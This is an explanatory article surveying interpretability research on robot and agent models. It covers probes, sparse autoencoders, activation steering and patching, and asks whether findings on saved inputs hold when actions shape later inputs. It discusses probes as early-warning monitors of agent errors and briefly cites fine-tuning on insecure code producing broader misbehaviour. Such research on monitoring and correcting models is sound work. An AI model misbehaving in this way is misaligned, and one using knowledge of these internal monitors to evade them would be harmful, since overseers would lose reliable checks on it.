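# Do interpretability findings from fixed inputs hold when a model's actions shape its later inputs?

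## What changes when a model's outputs become its later inputs

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network's internal numbers carry and which of those numbers produce a given output. Researchers usually check an interpretability finding on a fixed set of inputs, such as a collection of prompts or saved images. But many networks are now used in settings where their outputs change their later inputs. When a robot moves its arm, the next camera image shows the arm somewhere else. When a driving model turns the wheel, the car reaches a different stretch of road. When a language model runs a command, its next input includes the result. A finding that held on a fixed set of inputs may not hold in these settings.

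Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models both on fixed inputs and while their actions shaped their later inputs. They worked mainly with π0.5, a robot model that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns arm movements. They first ran recorded frames through π0.5 and three related models, and fitted linear formulas to estimate physical quantities, such as the position of the robot's hand, from each network's internal activations. On a held-out tenth of the data, the formulas predicted hand position with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect prediction. They then used formulas of this kind to steer π0.5 towards a chosen behaviour while it moved. When asked to pick up a mug of coffee, the unsteered model took the handle in 14% of 50 attempts and otherwise gripped the rim, with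 a finger in the coffee. With steering, it took the handle in 74%.

No one could have predicted that result from the score on saved frames. A high R² shows that the network's internal numbers carry information about position, but not whether changing those numbers alters the grasp, or whether the formula stays accurate once the push has moved the arm to places absent from the recordings. The two experiments also used different formulas, since the researchers fitted new ones for the live trials on 50 runs of the unsteered model.

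### The methods and their static tests

The check on saved frames is a static test, meaning that the model's outputs cannot change its inputs. The mug trials are live runs, where the model's outputs can affect what it receives next. Robotics papers call static tests "open loop" and live runs "closed loop", and they also call a live run a "rollout".

All the methods below start from activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from activations. A linear probe computes Wx + b, where x is the vector of activations at one layer and W and b are fitted to labelled examples. A static test measures how well the probe predicts the labels of examples it has not seen. For yes-or-no properties, the usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing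 scores 0.5). A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

An attribution scores how much each part of an input, or each component of the network, contributed to an output. A saliency map, for instance, uses gradients to estimate how sensitive an image classifier's answer is to each pixel. Researchers test attributions to components by altering those components and comparing the results with the scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a component's effect for a given input as the change in some measure of behaviour when reference values replace the component's activations. The attribution is faithful to the extent that scores and effects correlate across a set of inputs.

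Steering alters a model's behaviour by changing its activations during a run, usually from x to x + αv, where v is a direction and α is the strength. Clamping holds a neuron or feature at a fixed value while the model runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) selected clusters of neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "up" and set every neuron in a cluster to the same constant, whatever the robot's camera showed. A static test of steering or clamping measures how much the next output changes.

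A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Static tests measure how closely the sum matches the original activations and how few features it needs, but a close match does not guarantee that the model still works when the sum replaces the original. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained an SAE on π0.5 activations averaged over the 50 positions at which the model prepares its movements. The reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variance, yet inserting it into the model cut average task success in live runs from 89.9% to 3.3%. Feedback may not have caused this drop. Averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task, and comparing the model's movements on fixed inputs might also have revealed that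 loss. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports reconstruction statistics separately from success in live runs.

Activation patching is a way to find which activations carry a behaviour. A researcher takes two inputs that lead to different outputs, copies the activations at one location from one run into the other, and measures what fraction of the output difference the copy reproduces. A fraction near 1 means that the location carries most of the behaviour. Grant and colleagues applied this procedure to whole episodes. They recorded a robot model's activations while it successfully completed one task, then copied them, time step by time step, into the same model while it attempted another.

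### The loop in symbols

Let o_t be what the model observes at step t, a_t the action it takes, and h_t the history available to it. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), a paper on explaining the actions of language-model agents, writes the loop in this way:

h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

a_t ~ π(· | h_t)

Here π is the model, which gives each possible action a probability, and ~ means the action is drawn from those probabilities. The environment, such as a kitchen table or a website, responds to a_t with a new observation o_(t+1). The action and the new observation join the history, and the model chooses again. As *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) stresses, an agent's decision therefore depends on its earlier reasoning and the environment's earlier responses as well as the current observation.

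Some robot models keep no record of their earlier actions. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that their model computes each action from the current observation alone. Earlier actions still affect the model's later inputs, because each observation shows the arm's position after those actions.

Plain text generation is already a small loop. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word), reads it back as input and writes the next, with no outside environment involved. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a computation, explain how a model produces one specific token, so they leave out this loop. Whether a model wrote the text it is reading can affect how well an interpretability tool works. *Building Better Activation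 Oracles* (2026) studies models trained to interpret another model's activations. Replacing web text with the studied model's own reasoning in part of the training data raised their average benchmark score over three training runs from 0.244 to 0.274. The gain is modest and came from changing the training text, and the test involved no feedback.

The difference between a static test and a live run lies in what each one averages over. Let m(h) be any measurement of the model at history h, such as the length of its next movement or the error of a probe. A static test averages m over a fixed dataset D. A live run averages it over L, the collection of histories that this model produces in this environment. Now suppose that a researcher steers the model. The measurement at a given history becomes m′(h), and the steered model also produces a different collection of histories, L′. The effect of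 steering in live runs is then

(average of m′ over L′) − (average of m over L)

and adding and subtracting the average of m′ over L splits it in two:

direct part = average of (m′ − m) over L

feedback part = (average of m′ over L′) − (average of m′ over L)

A static test can estimate the direct part if D resembles L, but not the feedback part, because no history in D depends on the steering.

Two experiments by Häon and colleagues on the same robot arm differ in whether steering could change the model's later inputs. To test neurons associated with speed, they computed the steered movements at every step but executed only the unsteered model's movements. Clamping the "slow" neurons produced the shortest proposed movements, which shows the direct effect of steering but not whether a robot slowed this way would finish its task. To test neurons associated with height, they let the steered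 model move the arm, ten times per condition, and recorded how high it went. Clamping the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, a result that combines the direct effect of steering with its effect through later inputs.

### Context shift, feedback and intervention

Three changes separate an ordinary static test from a steered live run, and studies often make several of them at once.

Context shift is a change in the kind of input. A probe trained on chat prompts may fail on the transcript of an agent that has called twenty tools because the transcript doesn't look like a chat. A researcher can check for this failure without running the agent live, by feeding recorded transcripts through the model and scoring the probe on them. If the probe fails there, unfamiliar input is enough to explain the failure.

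Feedback begins when a model's inputs come from its own earlier actions instead of from recordings. How much this changes depends on who made the recordings. If the same model made them, in the same environment and on the same tasks, then D and L differ only by sampling noise, and a probe that only reads activations should score the same on both. If a human operator or another model made them, the live model can reach situations that the recordings lack, and its departures from them may grow or shrink during the episode. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their live probes on π0.5's own unsteered runs, which removed most of this gap before they began to steer.

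Intervention then replaces L with L′. Babu and colleagues report that their robot model completed 71.37% of simulated tasks without steering, but as few as 1.8% under strong steering at a fixed strength. In one of their examples, steering meant to raise the arm drove it into the top of a microwave. The drop in success alone does not establish the cause. The steering may be so strong that every movement is wrong, or each movement may be tolerable while the deviations accumulate. Running the same strengths on recorded frames would help distinguish these explanations.

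*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows how hard it is to isolate one change. It tested the same kind of steering on fixed inputs and with the model's actions shaping its later inputs. The steering edited the features active at the noun in the instruction, to make a robot reach for a different object from the one named. One set of features came from an SAE, and the other from a variant whose features are small groups of directions ("blocks").

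| Test | SAE features | Block features |
|---|---|---|
| Static: share of the patching effect reproduced | 81.9% | 83.8% |
| Live: task completed with the redirected object | 75.0% | 93.3% |

The gap grew from two points in the static test to eighteen in the live trials. This increase may not be due to feedback, because the live trials also used new scenes, a longer instruction and newly selected features. The scores also measure different outcomes. The static score concerns the endpoint of the first predicted stretch of movement, while the live score requires the object to end up in a basket. The paper reports no live test of its edits to image regions. Those edits applied to a fixed window of the picture, and in a live run they would have to follow the objects as they moved.

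### Three test beds

Most of the robot evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Buurmeijer and colleagues distinguish two designs. OpenVLA outputs movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model outputs words. π0.5 passes the activations of its vision-language part to a separate "action expert", which generates continuous motion. Researchers run both kinds on physical arms and in simulators such as LIBERO, a set of household manipulation tasks. They usually measure the success rate, the share of live runs in which the robot completes the task.

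Driving models allow the same comparison. With recorded footage, a researcher can check a model's planned path against the one the human driver took, but the model's plan doesn't change the next frame. A driving simulator moves the car as the model directs and renders the view from its new position, so a slight drift towards the kerb appears in the next image.

For language models, the loop runs through a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and memory that turn a model into an agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this layer the "harness" and describes the agent as a closed-loop system. The scaffold selects which part of the history the model receives, executes its tool calls, checks the results and determines when to retry or stop. Its effect on results can be large. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks,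 the older Anthropic model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% under one scaffold and 55.4% under another. A live result therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. Changing the scaffold may cause a context shift for a probe validated under the old one, even though the network itself has not changed.

Researchers draw three different conclusions about what this means for interpretability. Häon and colleagues hold that findings carry over. They argue that a model's internal concepts are causally tied to its actions, so researchers can find these concepts without live runs and then use them to control a moving robot. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) argue that acting in a loop undermines the standard methods, which assume that inputs stay comparable from one step to the next. Grant and colleagues treat live runs as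 the ground truth, and count a feature as part of a mechanism only if intervening on it produces the expected behaviour in those runs.

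## The view that static findings carry over

The argument for this view is that a trained network is a fixed function. Its weights do not change between the static test and deployment, and each step of a live run is the same computation that researchers study on saved inputs. In the notation above, a measurement m(h) depends on the history h and not on how h came about. An image of a gripper above a mug, given with the same instruction, produces the same activations whether it comes from a saved dataset or the robot has just moved the gripper there itself. A true claim about how the network processes an input therefore stays true whenever that input occurs.

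The same argument applies to steering. Clamping a neuron or adding a direction produces a slightly different network, m′, but m′ is also a fixed function, so m′(h) is the same whether the input h comes from a live run or a recording.

If this view is right, a finding that fails in live runs was never true of the inputs those runs produced. The researchers would have tested too few kinds of input and generalised too far. They could fix this by using data from more scenes and tasks, including failed attempts as well as successful ones, and would not need special methods to study feedback.

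Robotics researchers rarely state this argument in general form, but they rely on it whenever they take a finding made without live runs and apply it to a moving robot.

### Neurons chosen from the weights alone

Häon and colleagues rely on it most heavily, because they chose their neurons without running the model on any inputs. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models and VLAs, each feed-forward layer computes a weighted sum:

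FFN(x) = f_1(x)·w_1 + f_2(x)·w_2 + … + f_m(x)·w_m

Here f_i(x) is the activation of neuron i, which depends on the input, and w_i is the neuron's "value vector", a part of the weights that stays the same for every input. A value vector has the same dimensions as the activations from which the model computes its output token, so Häon and colleagues could pass each one directly through the model's output step and list the tokens it makes more likely. For one neuron in π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, the list included "slow", "slowest" and "calm". The researchers grouped neurons with similar lists, partly by hand and partly with an automatic search.

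Training a model to output only movements might have erased these word meanings. The researchers drew ten value vectors at random from every layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model it is built on, and checked whether at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens shared a pattern. Such patterns were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, so the meanings had survived in the weights. This did not show that the robot acted on them, so the researchers next clamped the neurons while a model controlled a robot.

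In the LIBERO simulator, the researchers clamped "fast" or "slow" neurons in OpenVLA, using groups of 10 or 20 neurons and strengths from 2 to 20. They ran each configuration ten times on each of ten long tasks. The arm moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, and the difference was statistically significant in all ten matched comparisons. Standardised effects ranged from close to zero (−0.091) to large (1.419). The researchers also clamped neurons associated with "up". Those from the later half of the network shifted the arm by 0.086 on average along the measured axis, compared with 0.007 for those from the earlier half. These were live runs, but the researchers measured movement, not whether the robot finished its task.

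For the physical trials, the researchers fine-tuned π0-FAST on their own recordings from a UR5 industrial arm. In 75 recordings the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at one of three heights, and in 120 it carried a toy seal to a plate at one of three speeds. The instructions mentioned neither height nor speed. The researchers then clamped six neurons at 10 and compared the results with those from the unsteered model, from clamping six random neurons at the same value, and from adding a word to the instruction ("low place penguin in basket").

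The effects of the "low" and "slow" neurons, described above, were stronger than those of the extra words. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal path as high and fast. The random neurons also changed little, which supports choosing neurons by meaning, although only one random set was tested, so we can't tell how much the effects vary between sets. On the physical arm, only the height trials were live runs.

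Later live tests of the same method gave weaker results. Babu and colleagues applied fixed clamping to OpenVLA on four groups of LIBERO tasks to raise the arm. At strengths of 5 and 10, the arm's mean height changed by less than two centimetres in every group. At 20, it was lower than without steering in all four groups, and the robot completed far fewer tasks. Their test may not exactly repeat the original method, because the procedure they describe selects neurons for six direction words, including "down". They also warn that mean height is a poor measure, since the arm has to come down to grasp things.

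Häon and colleagues themselves found that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models and tasks, so a vector aligned with "up" in one context may behave differently in another. The fixed-function argument allows for this because a value vector can stay the same while its effect on the output depends on everything else the network computes at that input. A list of likely tokens doesn't show that dependence.

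### Features learned from recordings

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) started from recordings. They passed 1,693 LIBERO episodes through one version of π0.5, and 2,000 episodes from DROID, a large collection of real-world robot recordings, through another. They also passed 428 LIBERO episodes through OpenVLA. They averaged the activations over all tokens at each time step and trained SAEs on the averages. Of the 120 features they inspected by hand, 95 matched a recognisable event or visual state, such as a grasp.

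Most of these features were narrow. Swann and colleagues call a feature "general" if it responds to the same kind of event across many episodes, and "memorised" if it responds to a few particular episodes or scenes. They labelled 30 features by hand and fitted a formula to sort the rest. For LIBERO it was

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

where σ converts any number into a probability. The other symbols are averages over the recordings: o is how many times the feature switches on in an episode where it is active, c is the share of episodes in which it is active, a is its peak activation, and r is the length of an active stretch as a share of the episode. By this measure, 97.4% of the features in the language part of π0.5 were memorised for LIBERO and 89.2% for DROID. For OpenVLA the figure was 99.6%.

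If these figures are right, they help explain how a true static finding can be useless in a live run. A feature may track one kitchen scene perfectly but not activate in another kitchen. DROID's lower figure also fits the idea that narrow data is the problem, since DROID has 1,545 tasks and LIBERO has 40. But Swann and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each dataset, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

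The formula also undercounts general features. If a feature switches on exactly once in every LIBERO episode, o and c both equal 1 and the first three terms sum to −0.51. The formula then labels the feature memorised unless its average peak activation is about 1 or more. Swann and colleagues describe a real example, a feature that marks the arm's starting position. It is active in 73% of episodes, whatever the scene or task, but its average peak is 0.037, and the formula gives it a probability of about 0.27 of being general.

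Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, argue that the high share of memorised features comes from how Swann and colleagues built and named them. Ahmed and Nag's team fitted their SAEs to each token separately instead of averaging, and chose names from a fixed list of concepts. They kept a name only if it held on episodes not used to choose it. For OpenVLA, those episodes included a task new to the method. Many feature names passed with a precision of at least 0.9, but none did for individual neurons or random directions. This is the best evidence here that broader testing is a remedy, at least for features that researchers only read. When the team clamped named features in live runs, most moved OpenVLA's arm as expected, but π0.5 moved against the named direction.

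Swann and colleagues tested steering on π0.5 in live LIBERO runs. They sorted OpenVLA's features but did not steer them. One π0.5 feature was active in the recordings when the gripper was above an object and about to grasp it. When they added this feature's direction from the tenth time step onwards, the robot approached the object and hovered there without picking it up. Another feature was active while the robot carried an object, and it grew stronger near the destination. When they added its direction, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket aside. The researchers describe both patterns in three tasks but give no success rates.

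These results support the labels the researchers had given the features based on recordings. But Swann and colleagues also report that many features with equally clear labels had weak or unpredictable effects when steered, so a clear label was not enough to predict a feature's effect in live runs.

### Observers and controllers

Buurmeijer and colleagues define what it would mean for a finding to carry over. A property is "observable" at a layer if one formula recovers it from the layer's activations for every input in a chosen set. It is "controllable" if one way of changing the activations brings a robot's behaviour into a target range for every input in that set. The property may concern one step, such as the next movement of the robot's arm, or a whole episode, such as which part of a mug the robot ends up holding.

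Their static tests covered properties of single steps. Hand position scored high, but the next movement was harder to predict than the robot's current state, and harder to predict on DROID than on LIBERO. They then pushed the activations of π0 and π0-FAST along the fitted directions on 50 LIBERO episodes and measured how much the models' proposed movements changed. Stronger pushes generally produced larger changes.

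For live runs they built a controller that adjusts its push at every step. Let ξ̂ = Wᵀx + b be the formula's estimate of the property, and suppose that it should not exceed ξ_max. When the estimate is too high, the controller adds

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂)·W / ‖W‖²

to the activations. Substituting x + u into the formula gives exactly ξ_max, and no smaller push would do. When the estimate is too low, the controller raises it to the lower limit in the same way, and when the estimate is within range it adds nothing.

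The table gives the share of live runs in which π0.5 behaved as the researchers preferred. The wine-bottle task used 100 simulated runs, and the other tasks used 50 runs each on a physical arm.

| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Changed instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds wine bottle by the base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Holds mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
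| Picks banana, not fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Picks glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Neurons chosen from the weights helped in three of the four tasks but made the fourth, grasping a wine bottle, much worse. When used to control how high the robot lifted an object, they kept the lift below 10 cm in about 74% of runs but never kept it above 20 cm. Häon and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry on their own robot arm, where "low" worked and "high" did not.

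The controller did better, but its formulas for the physical tasks came from live runs of the unsteered model. Its success therefore shows that findings from unsteered live runs can carry over to steered ones, but it doesn't show that findings from all recordings will.

### From single steps to whole episodes

The mug trials also show a limit of the fixed-function argument. The controller's guarantee follows from algebra, so it holds for every input, live or saved. At every step where the controller acted, the estimate ended up within the target range, but the robot still gripped the rim in 26% of runs. The guarantee covers the formula's output, while the grasp depends on what the rest of the network and the arm do afterwards. Buurmeijer and colleagues also note that the eventual grasp may not be detectable early in an episode, and that later intervention cannot undo a grasp already made.

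Even a claim about the robot's actual movements does not settle what happens over an episode. Suppose that at each step an unsteered robot closes a fraction k of the gap between its current height z and a target height z*, and that steering adds b centimetres to every movement:

z_(t+1) = z_t + k(z* − z_t) + b

A static test on any set of heights would correctly find that steering raises the next movement by b, whatever the value of k. But the effect over a whole episode depends on k. If k is greater than 0 and no more than 1, the arm settles b/k above the target. With b = 1 cm, that is 2 cm when k is 0.5 and 10 cm when k is 0.1. If k is 0, the arm rises by 1 cm at every step until something stops it.

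Someone who holds that static findings carry over can reply that k is also a fact about single steps. A broader static test could measure how the proposed movement changes with height, and a researcher could then calculate the whole path. The reply is correct, but the calculation also requires knowing how the arm responds to commands, which interpretability of the network does not supply. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes this dependence explicit. It defines concepts as quantities of the physical state, such as a position, and treats the model's movements as inputs to a physical system. A sequence of commands u takes the starting state x(0) to the final state F_u(x(0)), so the same commands can give different results from different starting points.

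Babu and colleagues similarly distinguish height, which the arm has at a single moment, from speed, which depends on how its position changes over time. Their model receives only the current observation, so they argue that it cannot compute speed in one forward pass, and that a neuron correlated with speed need not control it. This is slightly overstated, because a single pass can still output a longer or shorter movement. But longer movements may not make the episode faster if they cause the robot to miss the object and try again.

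Using broader data also works differently for reading and steering, because researchers can record an unsteered model's inputs in advance, but steering leads to new ones. When Swann and colleagues steered a robot, it left its gripper hovering over an object and took an empty gripper to the basket, which people demonstrating the task seldom do. Researchers could add such scenes to a static test, but they would have to run the steered model, or simulate both it and its surroundings, to find out which scenes it reaches.

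## The view that acting in a loop breaks the methods

Aghzal and colleagues argue that a language model can be a fixed function and still be hard to study while it acts as an agent. They doubt that current methods can explain an agent's failures at all, because those methods rest on assumptions that usually hold for short, fixed prompts but often don't hold for agents.

### What the methods assume

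Researchers who look for a circuit usually assume that a few components, acting at a few positions in the input, produce the behaviour. Aghzal and colleagues call this localizability. When it fails, a researcher has no obvious place to start and too many combinations to test. The assumption holds well for subject–verb agreement. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" differ in one noun, so a researcher can trace how that noun affects the verb. A web agent, by contrast, chooses its next click from a task description, a summary of the page, a list of options and a record of its earlier steps. Often no single word in these inputs is an obvious one to trace, and many components may each contribute a little to the choice.

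Activation patching also requires what they call stationarity, a baseline that stays comparable. Patching isolates a cause only if the two runs being compared differ in one known respect. After each action, an agent has a longer history and may see a different page, so the fifth step of one run may have no counterpart in another.

When researchers choose which activations to examine, they rely on temporal locality, the assumption that a model makes a decision at the point where the decision shows. But an agent may commit to a plan before it writes anything, or gradually over several steps. In an earlier version of the paper, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues add that an agent can make a wrong decision and then execute several steps properly. Researchers who examine the step where the run visibly fails would then miss the step that caused the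 failure.

The earlier version also describes a closed-system assumption, that the model alone determines the outcome. A web agent can perform the same computation before and after a website updates its content, yet succeed in only one of the two cases. Methods applied only to the network's internals cannot explain the difference. This is a serious problem for explaining outcomes but a less serious one for explaining the model's choices, because the website can affect the model's next click only through the model's input.

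Methods for finding features also depend on their training data. An SAE trained on ordinary text may have no feature for tracking a goal or choosing a tool. Probes and steering directions may also become less reliable when the context shifts, and the linear structure they rely on can change even within one conversation.

Aghzal and colleagues expect some agent errors to be harder to explain than others. If an agent drops a closing bracket from an otherwise correct command, they call the failure "surface-level" and think that existing methods may explain it. If the task names espn.com and the agent goes to Wikipedia, the plan is wrong even though every command may be well formed. They call this a "trajectory-level" failure and argue that current methods fall short in explaining it, though they accept that some failures lie between the two types.

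### The web-agent study

To illustrate the argument, Aghzal and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, as it navigated live websites. The tasks came from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, and the model had at most ten steps for each. Its prompt contained the task, up to three of its previous steps, a summary of the page and a list of available actions. The model had to write a one-sentence thought and then copy an action from the list, including the "selector", text that identifies an element on the page.

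Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list. Most often, the model named an element that the page did not have, such as "Search" or "Explore". When the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the CarMax site, it tried to type into a search box that was not among its options, although it could have clicked "Shop". Aghzal and colleagues treat these errors as trajectory-level failures, because the model seems to settle on a strategy that the website does not support. Their count may also include some surface-level slips, since a selector with a missing bracket is not on the list either.

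The researchers first looked for the components responsible for the errors. They amplified the output of each feed-forward layer tenfold, and separately added noise to each attention head (a component that moves information between positions). Some of these changes made valid actions invalid, but the results did not resemble the natural errors. In one case the model wrote a meaningless code ending in a long string of zeros. The researchers then scaled more than forty combinations of components. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of errors and broke 2.4% of valid actions. Also tripling the output of the heads in layer 27 fixed only 5.9% of errors and broke 27.6% of valid actions.

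Next they tested which part of the prompt mattered, using cases where the model had written "Search". The probability of that word was 0.672 after they added noise to the task description and 0.682 after they added it to the start of the selector. Noise in the action list cut it to 0.325, and restoring the original activations at layer 27 then raised it by 0.36. The action list matters, but the result doesn't show which property of the list leads to the error.

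The restoration itself may show very little. Layer 27 is the last of the model's 28 layers, and the best restoration brought the probability to between 0.68 and 0.70 whichever part had received the noise. We would expect this if the model computes the word directly from the restored activations. The figure of 0.36 would then measure the damage done by the noise, not where in the network the information travels.

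The researchers also tried to construct matched pairs. They took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action, deleted that action from the list and ran the agent again. It made an error in only 38% of cases and chose another valid action in the rest. They then compared both versions of each run one step later. The agent chose the same element in both versions in 28.1% of cases, and the word overlap between their pages was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the runs are no longer comparable enough for patching after a single step.

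Probes gave better results. The team trained them on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 from other episodes. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe on layer 18 predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Probes predicted errors better at the start of the selector, after the model had written its thought and the type of action.

The team then turned the probes into steering directions. If w is a probe's weight vector and σ contains the standard deviation of each activation, the direction is

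v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

where the division by σ is element by element and the minus sign makes v point towards valid actions. They tried five strengths at each of six combinations of position and layer. The table shows the highest share of errors fixed at each position, along with the best component intervention.

| Intervention | Errors fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
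| Steering at the start of the selector | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same steering, new list format | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Steering at the start of the selector's value | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Scaling attention heads and feed-forward layers | 8.9% | 2.4% |

The researchers replaced the list of actions, written in a data format called JSON, with a numbered list and asked the model to answer in the new style. They kept the tasks and selectors the same. Both the probe's accuracy and the effect of steering fell. Steering fixed about 35 of 41 errors in the old format and 18 of 31 in the new one. Because these counts are small, the size of the drop is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 7 to 48 percentage points.

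The 85% for steering and the 8.9% for components were measured at different positions. Aghzal and colleagues list the component results for the start of the selector's value, where steering fixed 46.3%. The gap at that position is still large, but smaller than the one between 85% and 8.9%. At the point where the probe gave its early warning, before the model wrote anything, steering fixed 41.5% rather than 85%.

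All these rates concern the next action, and an action counts as "fixed" if it is on the list, even if it doesn't help with the task. If the rates for the best steering held across all 2,071 actions, the error rate would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and steering would have caused about half of the remaining errors. This estimate leaves out the effect of each action on the model's later inputs.

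Finally, the team applied an existing SAE with 131,072 features to layer 27. The ten features that differed most between errors and valid actions mostly promoted words with no apparent connection to the behaviour.

### Which difficulties come from the loop

The probe lost accuracy under the new list format because of a context shift, not a feedback effect. The researchers had trained the probe on the agent's own episodes and tested it on other episodes by the same agent, so it reached 0.80 on inputs that the agent's actions had helped to produce. A context shift may also explain the SAE's problem, since it had learned its features from text. Training another SAE on agent episodes would show whether the data was the cause.

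A behavior can be hard to localize even when the model isn't acting in a loop. Aghzal and colleagues contrast their agent with factual recall, where replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" cleanly changes a model's answer from Paris to Rome. But Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found no single layer that retrieves a fact. They tested 2,000 prompts on each of two language models. The shortest route their search found used about six layers on average in one model and eight in the other. In more than 80% of cases, they also found a second set of layers that could produce the answer, though it is unclear whether the models normally use these alternatives. In factual recall, unlike in the web task, the researcher does know which words in the prompt to change.

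Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) similarly argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* that patching one position is not enough for models that write out their reasoning, although these models interact with nothing outside their own text.

Some agent decisions are easy to localize. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compares requests to analyse something with matched requests to execute something. Copying the activations at one position in layer 24 from the execution prompts into the analysis prompts made the model call a tool in 100% of held-out cases. The test used single prompts rather than live runs, but it suggests that localizability depends on the decision and that some decisions can still be localized in agents.

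A probe can also give early warning without a loop. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a probe on the last token of a single task prompt to predict whether the model should call a tool. In the web study, the probe's AUROC of 0.80 might reflect a commitment the agent formed over earlier steps, or just pages on which errors are likely. Scoring the probe separately on first steps, where the agent has no history, would help distinguish these explanations.

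One of the web results does come from the loop. When the researchers added noise to the action list at valid steps, the agent changed its decision only if the list was the sole source of the selector. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same selector value earlier and could recover it from the record of its own actions, a second copy that the live run had created. A researcher who tested only the list would underestimate its importance at those steps. Adding noise to both copies might solve this, but the researcher would have to locate them separately for each step.

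The diverging runs also involve feedback, since different clicks lead to different pages. It is unclear how much of the divergence came from deleting the action, because the study has no comparison in which the agent runs again with nothing deleted. Such runs might also differ, since a live website can change between visits and an agent may not repeat itself exactly. The runs also did not keep moving apart on every measure. The overlap between their pages rose from 0.52 after one step to 0.67 after three, while agreement on the chosen element stayed between 22% and 28%.

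At the first step, before the runs diverged, the pages were identical and the prompts differed by one deleted action. Ordinary patching could therefore be used on the 38% of cases that produced an error. Researchers often select prompts by how the model behaves, as Hochman and colleagues did when they chose facts their models already knew. The results would apply only to pages where removing one action leads to an error. Deleting an action also shifts every later token, so replacing it with another of equal length would work better.

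### Objections and replies

In the earlier version of the paper, Aghzal and colleagues answer three objections, including that developers need only test how agents behave. They agree that such tests are necessary, but reply that the tests don't show why an agent fails and can miss rare failures. If researchers knew how a model commits to a plan, they could watch for the commitment and intervene before the agent acts. The web probe is a step towards this because it predicts many errors in advance, but it doesn't explain them.

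A second objection is that better training will remove the failures. Proponents of the view expect better training to help, but argue that developers who train without understanding the cause can do damage that behavioural tests do not detect. They cite a study in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They also suggest that developers could use interpretability to target training at the components responsible for a failure.

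The third objection is that existing causal methods would work for agents if researchers applied them more carefully. Aghzal and colleagues grant that the methods give partial insight, as patching did when it pointed to the action list, but reply that testing components one at a time quickly becomes intractable when many of them contribute, and that comparisons become less reliable as the number of variables grows. They also acknowledge studying only one model on one task with a subset of the available methods. The objection has since gained support, at least for environments that a researcher can restore to an earlier state.

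### Matched comparisons in environments that researchers control

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built the kind of pairs that the web study lacked. Their agents, based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, moved files in a small simulated file system and had to leave locked files alone. The researchers made two copies of each saved history, identical except that one file started out locked in one copy and unlocked in the other. That lock never came up again in the history, so everything after the first message was consistent with both versions.

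They then patched activations from the locked copy into a run on the unlocked copy, at one layer and one group of positions, and measured how this changed the model's probability of moving the file. The best patch to the history reproduced 57% of the difference between the two copies for Qwen3-8B and 39% for Qwen3.5-9B. So patching can work inside an agent's history, though this environment made it easier because replaying the runs from their random seeds reproduced every saved state.

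These pairs still leave out part of the loop. Both copies contain the same earlier actions, but an agent that had read "locked" at the start might have acted differently from then on. Because the experiment holds the history fixed, it measures how the fact affects one decision but cannot measure how the fact would have changed the history.

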